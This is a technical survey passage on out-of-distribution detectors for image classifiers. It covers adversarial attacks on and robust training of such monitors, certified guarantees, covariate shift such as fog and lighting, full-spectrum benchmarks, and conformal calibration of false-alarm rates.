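| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 1.3% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.7% | 99.98% | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 31.0% | 89.8% | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 5.5% | 54.0% | 0.983 | 0.913 |
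| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 95.8% | 0.709 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 62.0% | 92.0% | 0.837 | 0.612 |

As with ProoD, the AUROC looks better than the result at a fixed threshold. The Mahalanobis monitor for traffic signs kept an AUROC of 0.705 under attack but missed every OOD image. A stronger attack might have weakened the monitor further, because the monitor slightly adjusts each image before scoring it and the attack did not account for that step.

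Changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 0.22, so these results are further evidence that loose proofs only partly explain why ordinary networks have tiny certified radii.

ALOE, a defence proposed by Chen and colleagues, trains the network to classify perturbed familiar images correctly and to give every class equal probability on perturbed outliers. It worked well on CIFAR-10 at the tested budget, but its AUROC fell to 0.755 at a budget of 4/255.

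In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) re-tested monitors that their developers had presented as robust, using larger perturbations and attacking both in-distribution and OOD images. Almost all of the monitors did worse than random guessing. The developers' own results may still be correct, since a defence can hold against small changes, or against changes to OOD images only, and fail outside those conditions.

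### Should a monitor flag an attack on the classifier?

An attacker can also change a familiar image so that the classifier mislabels it, without considering the monitor. Researchers disagree about what a robust monitor should do with such an image. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so the monitor should stay silent. The monitors they tested on CIFAR-10 flagged 4% to 13% of these images, which they considered a good result.

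Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, count an alarm on an attacked image as a success. They agree that the altered image belongs to the same distribution as the original, but argue that the classifier's attention map, which shows the parts of an image that most influence its decision, differs between the two. In their measurements, however, one attack often left the maps almost unchanged, so attention maps don't reliably identify attacked images.

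The two definitions conflict over the no-alarm guarantee. If an attacked image lies within the budget of a familiar one, a monitor with that guarantee provably raises no alarm. Chen and colleagues would count this as correct, while Lorenz and colleagues would count it as a miss. The view of Lorenz and colleagues has a practical advantage, because the classifier's answer is wrong and an alarm could prevent harm. But a monitor can't both flag these images and tolerate every harmless change of the same size unless it can distinguish the two kinds of change.

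Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 monitors that attach to an already trained network. The table gives AUROCs for five of them on an ImageNet ResNet-50. An AUROC of 1 means the monitor perfectly separates attacked images from unaltered ones. PGD takes many small steps within a budget of 4/255, and FGSM takes a single step. Masked PGD can change one patch of the image by any amount, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

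| Monitor | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.900 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.510 | 0.733 | 0.651 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.557 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.041 | 0.222 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.744 | 0.638 |

The relative Mahalanobis score is the distance to the closest class mean minus the distance to the mean of all the training data. PGD probably makes the classifier so confident in a wrong class that the output-based scores rank attacked images as more familiar than real ones.

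The Mahalanobis monitor catches almost every PGD image but is no better than chance against DeepFool. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can push the features far from every class mean, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes. None of these attacks was designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance low, so a score of 0.9995 is no evidence of robustness against an attack that is. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of tests, the last of which uses adaptive attacks, but they do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for an OOD monitor.

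### A large perturbation that the monitor cannot see

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a Mahalanobis monitor with and without an adaptive attacker. The attack is unusual because it changes a correctly classified image by at least a set amount, until people can hardly recognise it, without changing the classifier's label. A good monitor should flag the result, since the classifier is confident about an image that looks to a person like coloured noise.

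The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-18, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on held-out images. In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs but only about 9% of those altered by an ℓ2 distance of about 12. The classifier still gave every altered image its original label, with a confidence close to 1. Monitors based on softmax confidence and energy flagged none of the altered images. The Mahalanobis monitor flagged all of them but only 70% of ordinary house-number photographs, so it detected the altered images more easily than real OOD data.

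Borji then made the attack keep the Mahalanobis distance small as well. The monitor no longer flagged any of the images, although they had changed as much as before and the classifier kept the label on at least 99% of them. A second Mahalanobis monitor, fitted to different images, also missed all of them. The attacker therefore needs to know what kind of monitor is running but not its exact means and covariance. Knowledge of the network matters more, since another network kept the original label on only about half of the images made for the ResNet-18 without the distance condition.

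Other distance monitors did no better:

- A nearest-neighbour monitor based on the angle between feature vectors flagged none of the images, even when the attack ignored it.
- Adding a Mahalanobis monitor on an earlier layer caught 22% of the images until the attack took both layers into account, after which neither monitor flagged any.
- A monitor with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the attack completely. But Borji had set its threshold on the images used to fit it, and its false-alarm rate on new images was 77%. With a threshold set on held-out images, it also flagged nothing.

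On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis monitor flagged only 43% of the images before the attack took it into account, and none afterwards. The monitor's early success therefore depended on the type of network as well as on the attacker not knowing about the monitor.

These results are consistent with the certificates. An ℓ2 change of 12 visibly alters the image, shifting each of the 3,072 values by about 0.22 on average. Its ℓ2 length is about 22 times that of the largest change allowed by a budget of 0.01 per value. A certificate around the original photograph does not extend that far, and the stay-flagged guarantee does not apply to the altered image because the monitor never flagged it.

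The experiment does show that a low distance score doesn't guarantee that an image is recognisable. It deliberately produces feature collapse, in which an unrecognisable image gets almost the same features as an ordinary member of a class. To rule this out, a certificate would have to guarantee a minimum score for every unrecognisable image, not just for the neighbourhood of one image. Nobody can define the set of unrecognisable images mathematically, and pixel distance from the original is too poor a guide to which images belong in it.

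### Training on perturbed images

ALOE has several successors. ATD, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed, takes features from an adversarially trained classifier and trains a discriminator on real and generated outliers. It perturbs the real images during training but not the generated ones, because perturbing those makes training unstable. RODEO (2024) uses models trained on images and text to add outliers to the training data.

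Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, train a single classifier f to resist both kinds of attack on the monitor. For a familiar image x with label y, the main part of the loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

and for an outlier it is

KL(f(x), U) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and U gives every class the same probability. The maximum is over every perturbation δ within the budget, although training can only approximate it with an attack. The first term in each line makes the network confident on familiar images and uncertain on outliers. The second term keeps its output steady when an attacker changes the image. An additional term for familiar images stops the network from extending each class much farther than the budget requires, which would reduce its accuracy.

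In a two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a network had to be trained on perturbed versions of both familiar points and outliers to resist attacks on both. A network trained only on perturbed familiar points resisted attacks on those points, but attackers could still get outliers past it. Training only on perturbed outliers protected the network against attacks on outliers but left it vulnerable to attacks on familiar points.

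The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six OOD sets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
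| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

HALO resists attacks best on average, but it detects unaltered OOD images less well than plain outlier exposure. ATD's average depends heavily on handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.955 with both groups attacked, compared with an average of 0.396 on the other five sets. ALOE's AUROC of 0.765 on unaltered images is far below the 0.983 its developers reported. One likely reason is that it was trained for a perturbation budget eight times as large, but the network and the outlier images also differed.

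These gains do not carry over well to harder data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method reached an AUROC of 0.5 when both groups were attacked.

HALO's monitor normally uses GEN, a score based on how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, not on distance. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced GEN with the relative Mahalanobis score, the average AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.832 on unaltered images and from 0.627 to 0.596 with both groups attacked. Robust training evidently changes the features in a way that doesn't suit this score.

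Some evidence suggests that HALO's results are not just due to weak attacks. Tripling the number of attack steps from 40 to 120 lowered the AUROC by less than 0.001, and attacks that didn't use the network's gradients were less effective. The results for ATOM are a reason for caution, however. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.498 for ATOM on CIFAR-100 images attacked with a budget of 8/255, but Meinke and colleagues had already lowered the released version's AUROC to 0.144 with a smaller budget of 0.01. The two networks were trained differently, which may explain the gap, but the later attack could also have been weaker.

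A certificate would remove this doubt, because it holds for any attack within the perturbation budget. On the same CIFAR-100 images, with a budget of 8/255 for the OOD images only, ProoD had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.392. HALO's AUROC under attack was higher, at 0.675, but that is only an upper bound on its worst-case AUROC, which could be as low as 0.

### Using perturbations to detect unfamiliar images

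A monitor can also perturb images itself. PRO, which Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, relies on the observation that small changes usually reduce a network's confidence more on OOD images than on familiar ones. Instead of the confidence c(x) of the image itself, it aims to use the lowest confidence nearby:

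c*(x) = min c(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PRO approximates this minimum by taking a few steps that should reduce the confidence and keeping the lowest value it finds.

The table compares CIFAR-10 monitors on an ordinary network and on one trained to resist common image corruptions. It gives averages over six OOD sets, with no attacker.

| Monitor | Missed, ordinary network | AUROC | Missed, robust network | AUROC |
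|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 37.2% | 0.898 | 32.9% | 0.916 |
| PRO with softmax | 31.4% | 0.901 | 26.4% | 0.916 |
| GEN | 41.0% | 0.903 | 42.9% | 0.921 |
| PRO with GEN | 29.6% | 0.918 | 19.8% | 0.950 |
| Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 0.879 | 66.8% | 0.749 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% | 0.922 | 30.0% | 0.933 |

PRO works best on the robust network, where it outperforms the nearest-neighbour score. The Mahalanobis score gets much worse on that network, as the relative version did with HALO. On ImageNet, PRO helps little or not at all, probably because familiar images also lose more confidence under perturbation when there are many classes.

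Chen, Yeh and colleagues did not test PRO against an attacker, but an exact version would guarantee that any OOD image the original monitor flags stays flagged after an attacker moves it by at most ε. Suppose the original monitor flags an OOD image u because c(u) is below its cut-off, and an attacker moves u to u′. The neighbourhood of u′ contains u, so c*(u′) is no higher than c(u), and the exact version flags u′ too.

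PRO's search has no such guarantee, because starting from u′ it may not find u or any other image with low confidence. The monitor could restore the guarantee by computing a proven lower limit on the confidence, for instance from interval bounds, and raising an alarm whenever that limit is below the cut-off. This would cause more false alarms, since a loose limit would be below the cut-off for many familiar images too.

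For a distance score with Lipschitz constant L, the same method amounts to lowering the threshold by Lε. In the small network, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would lower the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.36. The monitor would still accept v and all three training inputs, and the certified radius of u would grow from 0.12 to 0.22. With normalised features and a constant of 146, as in the ResNet-56 example, the same budget would lower the threshold so far that the monitor would flag every input.

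## What do lighting, noise and other ordinary changes do to alarms?

Ordinary changes, such as fog, a darker sky or a camera shifted slightly to one side, usually alter a photograph far more than monitors' guarantees allow for. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should raise an alarm on such images, because the network may still classify them correctly. In tests, distance scores respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes, and a single score doesn't show which caused an alarm.

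### How large ordinary changes are

Adding 0.1 to every value of a 32 by 32 colour image brightens it and changes it by 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 5.5 in ℓ2, before any values are cut off at 1. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees of ProoD and DISTRO cover ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.01, a tenth of that brightening. The largest ℓ2 radius that Béthune and colleagues report for their signed-distance networks is 0.282, which covers a uniform brightening of 0.005, just over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

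The size of most other changes depends on the picture. The table gives their sizes for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image of a white 16 by 16 pixel square on a black background.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of one pixel sideways | 1 | 9.8 |
| Horizontal blur, averaging three neighbouring pixels | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Fog, mixing in 30% white | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Sensor noise with standard deviation 0.05, before cut-off | about 0.18 | 2.8 |
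| New camera, one pixel to the side and 10% darker | 1 | 9.7 |

Neither norm measures how different the pictures look. The shifted square looks the same as before but has the largest possible ℓ∞ change, as does a handwritten stroke that moves by one pixel. In an image whose brightness rises smoothly from black on the left to white on the right, the same shift changes each value by only 0.03, and the blur changes almost nothing.

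A larger budget would not solve the problem. Every image lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 of every other, so a no-alarm guarantee with a budget large enough to cover the shifted square would cover every other image too, and the monitor could never raise an alarm. Even with a budget of 0.5, the regions around any two images overlap, so no monitor could have a no-alarm guarantee for one and a stay-flagged guarantee for the other.

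A norm budget also includes changes that lighting and lenses don't produce. With ε = 0.1, each of the 3,072 values may rise or fall independently by up to 0.1. Uniform brightening is one of the possible combinations, and the monitor has to tolerate all of them.

### Certificates for brightness and rotation

A certificate can instead cover one kind of change. The engineer writes the altered image as a formula with a few parameters, such as a brightness shift t or an angle of rotation, and proves the guarantee for every parameter value in a chosen range. In the small network, adding t to both inputs gives

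h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2t)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

so uniform brightening affects only h1. The table compares box monitors built to tolerate different changes around the three training inputs.

| Changes covered | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change up to 0.1 in ℓ∞ | [0.8, 3.2] | [0.8, 2.2] | silent | silent |
| Any change up to 0.5 in ℓ∞ | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | silent | silent |
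| Brightness shift up to 0.5 | [0, 4] | [1, 2] | alarm | alarm |
| Brightness shift up to 0.5, plus any change up to 0.05 | [0, 4.1] | [0.9, 2.1] | silent | alarm |

The monitor in the third row tolerates large brightness shifts and still flags u. It also flags v, which differs from a in only one input and so isn't a uniformly brightened copy of a. Adding a small norm budget removes the nuisance alarm on v and keeps the alarm on u.

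A zonotope preserves this advantage because its shared symbol for the brightness cancels in h2, whereas plain interval bounds would lose it. Rotation is harder because each new pixel is a blend of several old ones and does not depend linearly on the angle. An engineer can split the range of angles into short steps and bound every pixel over each step. Covering 10 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees takes 100 proofs per image. Combining rotation with a sideways shift and a change of brightness, at 100 steps each, takes a million proofs per image.

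Randomized smoothing can also work on brightness alone, with the monitor averaging its decision over random brightness shifts instead of separate noise on every value. With the numbers from the earlier smoothing example, the certified radius is again 0.32, but it now refers to brightness. A uniform shift of 0.32 is an ℓ2 change of 17.7. The proof fails once the camera cuts off values at 0 or 1, because a later shift cannot restore the lost detail.

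Such certificates apply to real changes only as far as the formula describes them. A uniform brightness shift, for example, doesn't describe a real lamp, which casts shadows and lights one side of an object more than the other. Cheng's box monitor, GOOD, ProoD, DISTRO and the signed-distance networks all have guarantees for norm budgets, not for a range of angles or brightness levels. The guarantee for GOOD's handwritten-digit network covers a brightness change of 0.1, because its budget is 0.3, but the guarantees for its CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 0.01, do not.

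### Is an alarm on a foggy image false?

Suppose a network correctly recognises a pedestrian in fog and the monitor raises an alarm. Whether the alarm is false depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect.

| Image | New classes | Departures from the training distribution | Inputs the network cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class in fog, correct answer | false alarm | correct alarm | false alarm |
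| Known class in fog, wrong answer | false alarm | correct alarm | correct alarm |
| Ordinary image, wrong answer | false alarm | false alarm | correct alarm |
| New class | correct alarm | correct alarm | correct alarm |

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) argues that a monitor should tolerate covariate shift, because machine learning aims to produce networks that work beyond their training data, and a monitor that rejects every change in appearance defeats this aim. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing monitors, takes the same position. It counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still call it a dog.

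Their formal definition of OOD data is hard to reconcile with this position. Under that definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability. If the training data contain practically no foggy images, a set of foggy dog images is OOD, even though dogs are a known class.

Other researchers think detectors should raise an alarm for these changes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should respond to covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) note that in some specialised imaging, a change in image quality can be a sign of equipment failure. An engineer would want to know about a failing sensor even if the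 classifier is still accurate.

The last column of the table follows Averly and Chao's proposal that the monitor should accept a familiar or altered image only if the network classifies it correctly. Viviers and colleagues object that every network would then have its own rules for rejecting data. The approach also requires a good classifier, which an engineer who only wants to check the camera may not have.

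Researchers have not settled whether images with covariate shift count as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them as in-distribution data in one test and as "closed-set OOD data" in another.

A correct warning that an input is unfamiliar doesn't mean the system is in danger. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: the network may generalise to the new input, and the whole system may stay safe even if the network makes a mistake.

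Lin and colleagues simulated a cart that has to keep a pole upright. A small network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons pushed the cart left or right. They changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each setting. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. For many settings, the sequences of positions and angles became very unlikely under the training data, yet the system kept a comfortable safety margin. The controller performed well on average with a different pole mass, but did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths.

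Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting whether the system will become unsafe, instead of whether its input is unfamiliar. Their method assumes that the monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles. A camera-based vehicle gets those positions from a vision network, which fog may disrupt, so it would probably still need a check on the images.

The definition also determines which guarantee is useful. A monitor that should ignore small changes in daylight, like Cheng's, needs a guarantee that these changes won't raise an alarm, while one that should detect a dirty lens needs a guarantee that the image stays flagged when the dirt moves or the light changes.

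### Full-spectrum tests

In a standard test, the monitor has to separate ordinary images of known classes from images of new ones. A full-spectrum test adds images of the known classes whose appearance has changed, and counts any alarm on them as false. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, using the benchmark's collection of nearly 40 methods. The full-spectrum test was a significant challenge for all current approaches. Training on artificially altered images helped in both tests.

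The AUROC in a full-spectrum test is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and altered images. For example, suppose a score separates new classes from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.85, but from altered images with only 0.55. If the two groups are equally large, the combined AUROC is 0.70. The average depends on the share of altered images in the test, so an engineer should ask for both figures.

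The new classes usually appear in clear photographs, while some familiar classes appear in degraded ones. A monitor that responds strongly to image quality may then rank a dog photographed in fog as less familiar than a clear picture of an unknown animal. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-FS-X, which alters the appearance of known and new classes in the same ways, so researchers can measure the effect of a new class separately from that of a new style.

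*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods that adjust a network's activations before scoring its outputs. A version of ASH, which removes most of an input's activations, performed best in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet and a 200-class subset. The paper's own method performed about as well as the rest.

Some methods try to remove the influence of appearance. Yang and colleagues propose a score, SEM, that combines a probability based on high-level features with one based on low-level statistics that describe only the image's style. The combination is meant to cancel the style and leave the content. They report that SEM clearly outperformed earlier methods on their three full-spectrum benchmarks.

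*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) changes the training data instead. Its system, SONA, uses a diffusion model to replace the object in a training image while keeping much of the background, so it might turn a barn into an airliner. A network trained on such pairs can't rely on the background to recognise an outlier. SONA reached an AUROC of about 0.88 on new classes that resemble the known ones, roughly 0.06 above earlier methods. This figure doesn't measure how well the system tolerates ordinary changes such as fog.

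*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* also tests detectors on altered images, but counts alarms on them as correct, whereas a full-spectrum test rewards detectors for not raising them. If fog has no effect on a monitor's scores, the monitor gets an AUROC of 0.5 for separating foggy images from clear ones. That result is ideal in a full-spectrum test but a complete failure in a test that counts alarms on foggy images as correct. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) acknowledge this conflict in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* and propose a new metric, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to account for both aims.

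### Does a new style count as much as a new class?

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid a strict division between familiar and unfamiliar images. They graded about 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection by how much their content and appearance differed from ImageNet, with eight levels for each. This gave 64 groups. Their procedure had three steps:

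1. Describe each image with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.
2. Multiply the features by an orthogonal matrix, trained on text so that one half of the result describes content and the other half appearance.
3. Measure the distance in each half to the tenth-nearest ImageNet image, and assign a level.

They then used each group as OOD data for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, leaving out groups with too few images. Because ImageNet-21K contains few unusual styles, they also generated 5,000 artificial images for each of the 64 combinations, in styles such as watercolour and papercut. The table shows the average change in AUROC with each additional level.

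| Score | Photographs: content | Photographs: appearance | Generated images: content | Generated images: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| ODIN | +0.053 | −0.005 | +0.027 | +0.007 |
| Mahalanobis | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| Nearest neighbour | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |

On the ImageNet-21K images, the nearest-neighbour score responded most strongly to new content. Changes in appearance made unfamiliar objects slightly harder to detect with all four scores. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes interfere with the features that describe the object.

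On the generated images, the effect of appearance was reversed, apparently because a drastic style counts as unfamiliar in itself. The two distance scores were affected most, and the Mahalanobis score responded slightly more to appearance than to content. Its AUROC trended upward by about 0.20 over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest. A monitor using this score might therefore flag a papercut image of a dog mainly because of its style.

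The study does not measure that directly, because it used every group as OOD data and none as familiar images in a new style. The split between content and appearance is also imperfect. The appearance half of the features still predicted the correct ImageNet class, out of 1,000, for 7.3% of images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Generated images may also contain traces of the generator that make them easier to detect at any level.

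The Mahalanobis score was also weak on this network. Its AUROC over the whole ImageNet-21K collection was 0.523, compared with 0.654 for the nearest-neighbour score. The eight methods tested did not include Mahalanobis++.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Viviers and colleagues tested whether monitors can detect a drop in image quality when the content stays the same. They trained the monitors only on unaltered images. Their test images came from CIFAR10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

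One comparison covered several generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like without using class labels. GLOW, for example, is a normalizing flow, a type of network that assigns each image a probability density. A blurred image has little fine detail and often gets a higher density than a sharp one, so low density is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar.

Viviers and colleagues therefore use both the logarithm of the density and the length of its gradient with respect to the image. They measure how far each lies from its average on ordinary images, in standard deviations, and add the two distances. Because deviations in either direction count, an image with unusually high density also counts as unfamiliar.

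The paper's own model, CovariateFlow, separates the fine detail of an image from a smoothed version and estimates how probable the detail is given the smoothed image, so it doesn't have to learn what every kind of object looks like. The diffusion model reconstructs a slightly noisy copy of the image and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The table gives AUROCs at the mildest and most severe levels.

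| Monitor | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOW, density only | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.443 to 0.052 | 0.392 to 0.022 |
| GLOW, gradient only | 0.000 to 0.005 | 0.554 to 0.855 | 0.604 to 0.912 |
| GLOW, combined score | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.487 to 0.820 | 0.496 to 0.910 |
| CovariateFlow, combined score | 0.995 to 0.998 | 0.501 to 0.894 | 0.553 to 0.959 |
| Diffusion model | 0.756 to 0.996 | 0.487 to 0.951 | 0.482 to 0.450 |

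The density alone detects noise perfectly but ranks nearly every severely blurred image as more familiar than a sharp one. The gradient alone has the opposite weakness. The diffusion model's AUROC rises from 0.545 to 0.861 as fog becomes severe, but for brightness it stays between 0.50 and 0.53 at every severity. Almost any of these monitors could therefore look excellent or useless in a test with only one kind of corruption, depending on the kind.

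Over all 19 corruptions, CovariateFlow averaged 0.749, GLOW with the combined score averaged 0.693, and the diffusion model averaged 0.675. CovariateFlow's average was 0.659 at the mildest level and 0.817 at the most severe. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with 15 corruptions, it averaged 0.723.

None of these monitors measures distance in a classifier's features, so the results are only weak evidence of how the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score would respond. CovariateFlow works directly on the image and could run alongside a distance monitor to catch camera faults that don't show up in the classifier's features.

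### Real cameras and lights

Software that darkens or blurs a finished image only imitates what happens in a camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) captured such changes with a real camera. They showed 2,000 images from a 200-class collection on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 pictures of them. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. For comparison, they took five pictures of each image with automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

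The experiment used three scores on an EfficientNet-B0 classifier: softmax confidence, ODIN and ViM. ViM combines the class outputs with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. All three scores clearly separated the original images from pictures of textures, but the new photographs' scores were spread across the whole range, from clearly familiar to clearly unfamiliar.

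Some photographs were so dark or overexposed that they had lost the details needed to recognise the object, while others hardly differed from the originals. Labelling them all as familiar, or all as OOD, would therefore make many of the monitor's decisions count as errors. Baek and colleagues consider Averly and Chao's definition more suitable here because it depends on whether the network still classifies each photograph correctly.

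The experiment holds the content fixed, so any change in the score comes from the camera, the lamps or the screen. It doesn't include fog, rain or a new viewpoint, and photographing a screen may add effects that a street scene would not have. The classifier had the most trouble with conditions that an engineer can sometimes change. Choosing better camera settings improved accuracy significantly, and the best settings for the network were not always the ones that looked best to people. A vehicle could therefore respond to some alarms by adjusting the camera before slowing down.

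### One score cannot identify the change

Choosing that response requires knowing what caused the alarm. A better exposure may fix a dark image, but it won't help with an animal the network has never seen. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing scores can be used to tell such causes apart. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they collected Mahalanobis, energy and other scores for flipped and adversarially altered photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. The scores separated these images well from ordinary ones, but overlapped heavily between the different kinds of unfamiliar image. Identifying the kind of image from its score was much less accurate than detecting that it was unfamiliar.

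The small network has the same problem. Brightening the training input b by 0.33 changes its features from (3, 1) to (3.67, 1). Its nearest-neighbour score is then 0.67, the same as u's, so any threshold flags both inputs or neither.

Jaziri and colleagues prove a general version of this. If different inputs can share a score, at least two other input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. The proof makes some inputs more common and others with the same score rarer, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Any single score of this kind therefore misses some changes, but the proof doesn't show that fog or any other particular change is one of them.

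DISC uses a diffusion model to remove noise from an image in many steps and records several measures of similarity along the way, producing a list of numbers instead of one score. On images and tabular data, it detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the best existing methods and could also classify the kind of shift.

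## Does a guaranteed false-alarm rate hold when the inputs shift?

A guaranteed false-alarm rate usually doesn't hold when the inputs shift. An engineer can set a threshold that provably limits the false-alarm rate of any distance score, but the proof applies only if familiar inputs keep coming from the same distribution. After a shift, a monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate can have a rate of 25% or more. Methods that correct for a shift need information about it that engineers rarely have, and they often lower the detection rate. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses.

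### How calibration works

The engineer holds back n familiar inputs from training as a calibration set and computes their scores. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ α. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so it works for a Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour distance or any other score.

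With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm for the top five positions, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. Ties can only lower this rate.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, whatever the distribution is. Camera frames often violate it because frames from one drive share weather and light, which makes a frame from the next drive not exchangeable with them.

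With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits how strict the false-alarm target can be. At ten frames a second, one false alarm per hour means α = 1/36,000, so the engineer needs at least 35,999 calibration inputs before the monitor can raise any alarm.

P-values also put scores with different units on a common scale. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses this to merge several scores from one network into a single test.

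### Average rates, actual rates and single inputs

As Bates and colleagues pointed out, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the actual rate depends on the set in use. In the example, the actual rate is the share of familiar inputs that score above the fifth-highest calibration score. If the calibration inputs are independent, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability that this rate exceeds a given level. The rate exceeds 5% if fewer than five of the 99 calibration scores fall among the top 5% of scores for all familiar inputs, which has a probability of 44.5%. The probability that it exceeds 9% is 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same binomial rule for monitors that update themselves.

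An engineer who wants more certainty can use the second-highest calibration score as the threshold. The actual rate then has a 3.9% chance of exceeding 5%, but the average rate falls to 2%, so the monitor also detects fewer out-of-distribution inputs. A larger calibration set avoids this loss. With 9,999 inputs and the usual threshold, the actual rate lies between about 4.6% and 5.4% for 95% of calibration sets.

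Neither version guarantees the false-alarm rate for each input separately. Suppose that 10% of familiar images show night scenes, and that the monitor flags 2% of day images and 32% of night images. The overall rate is the promised 5%, but on a night drive the monitor raises a false alarm on about a third of the frames.

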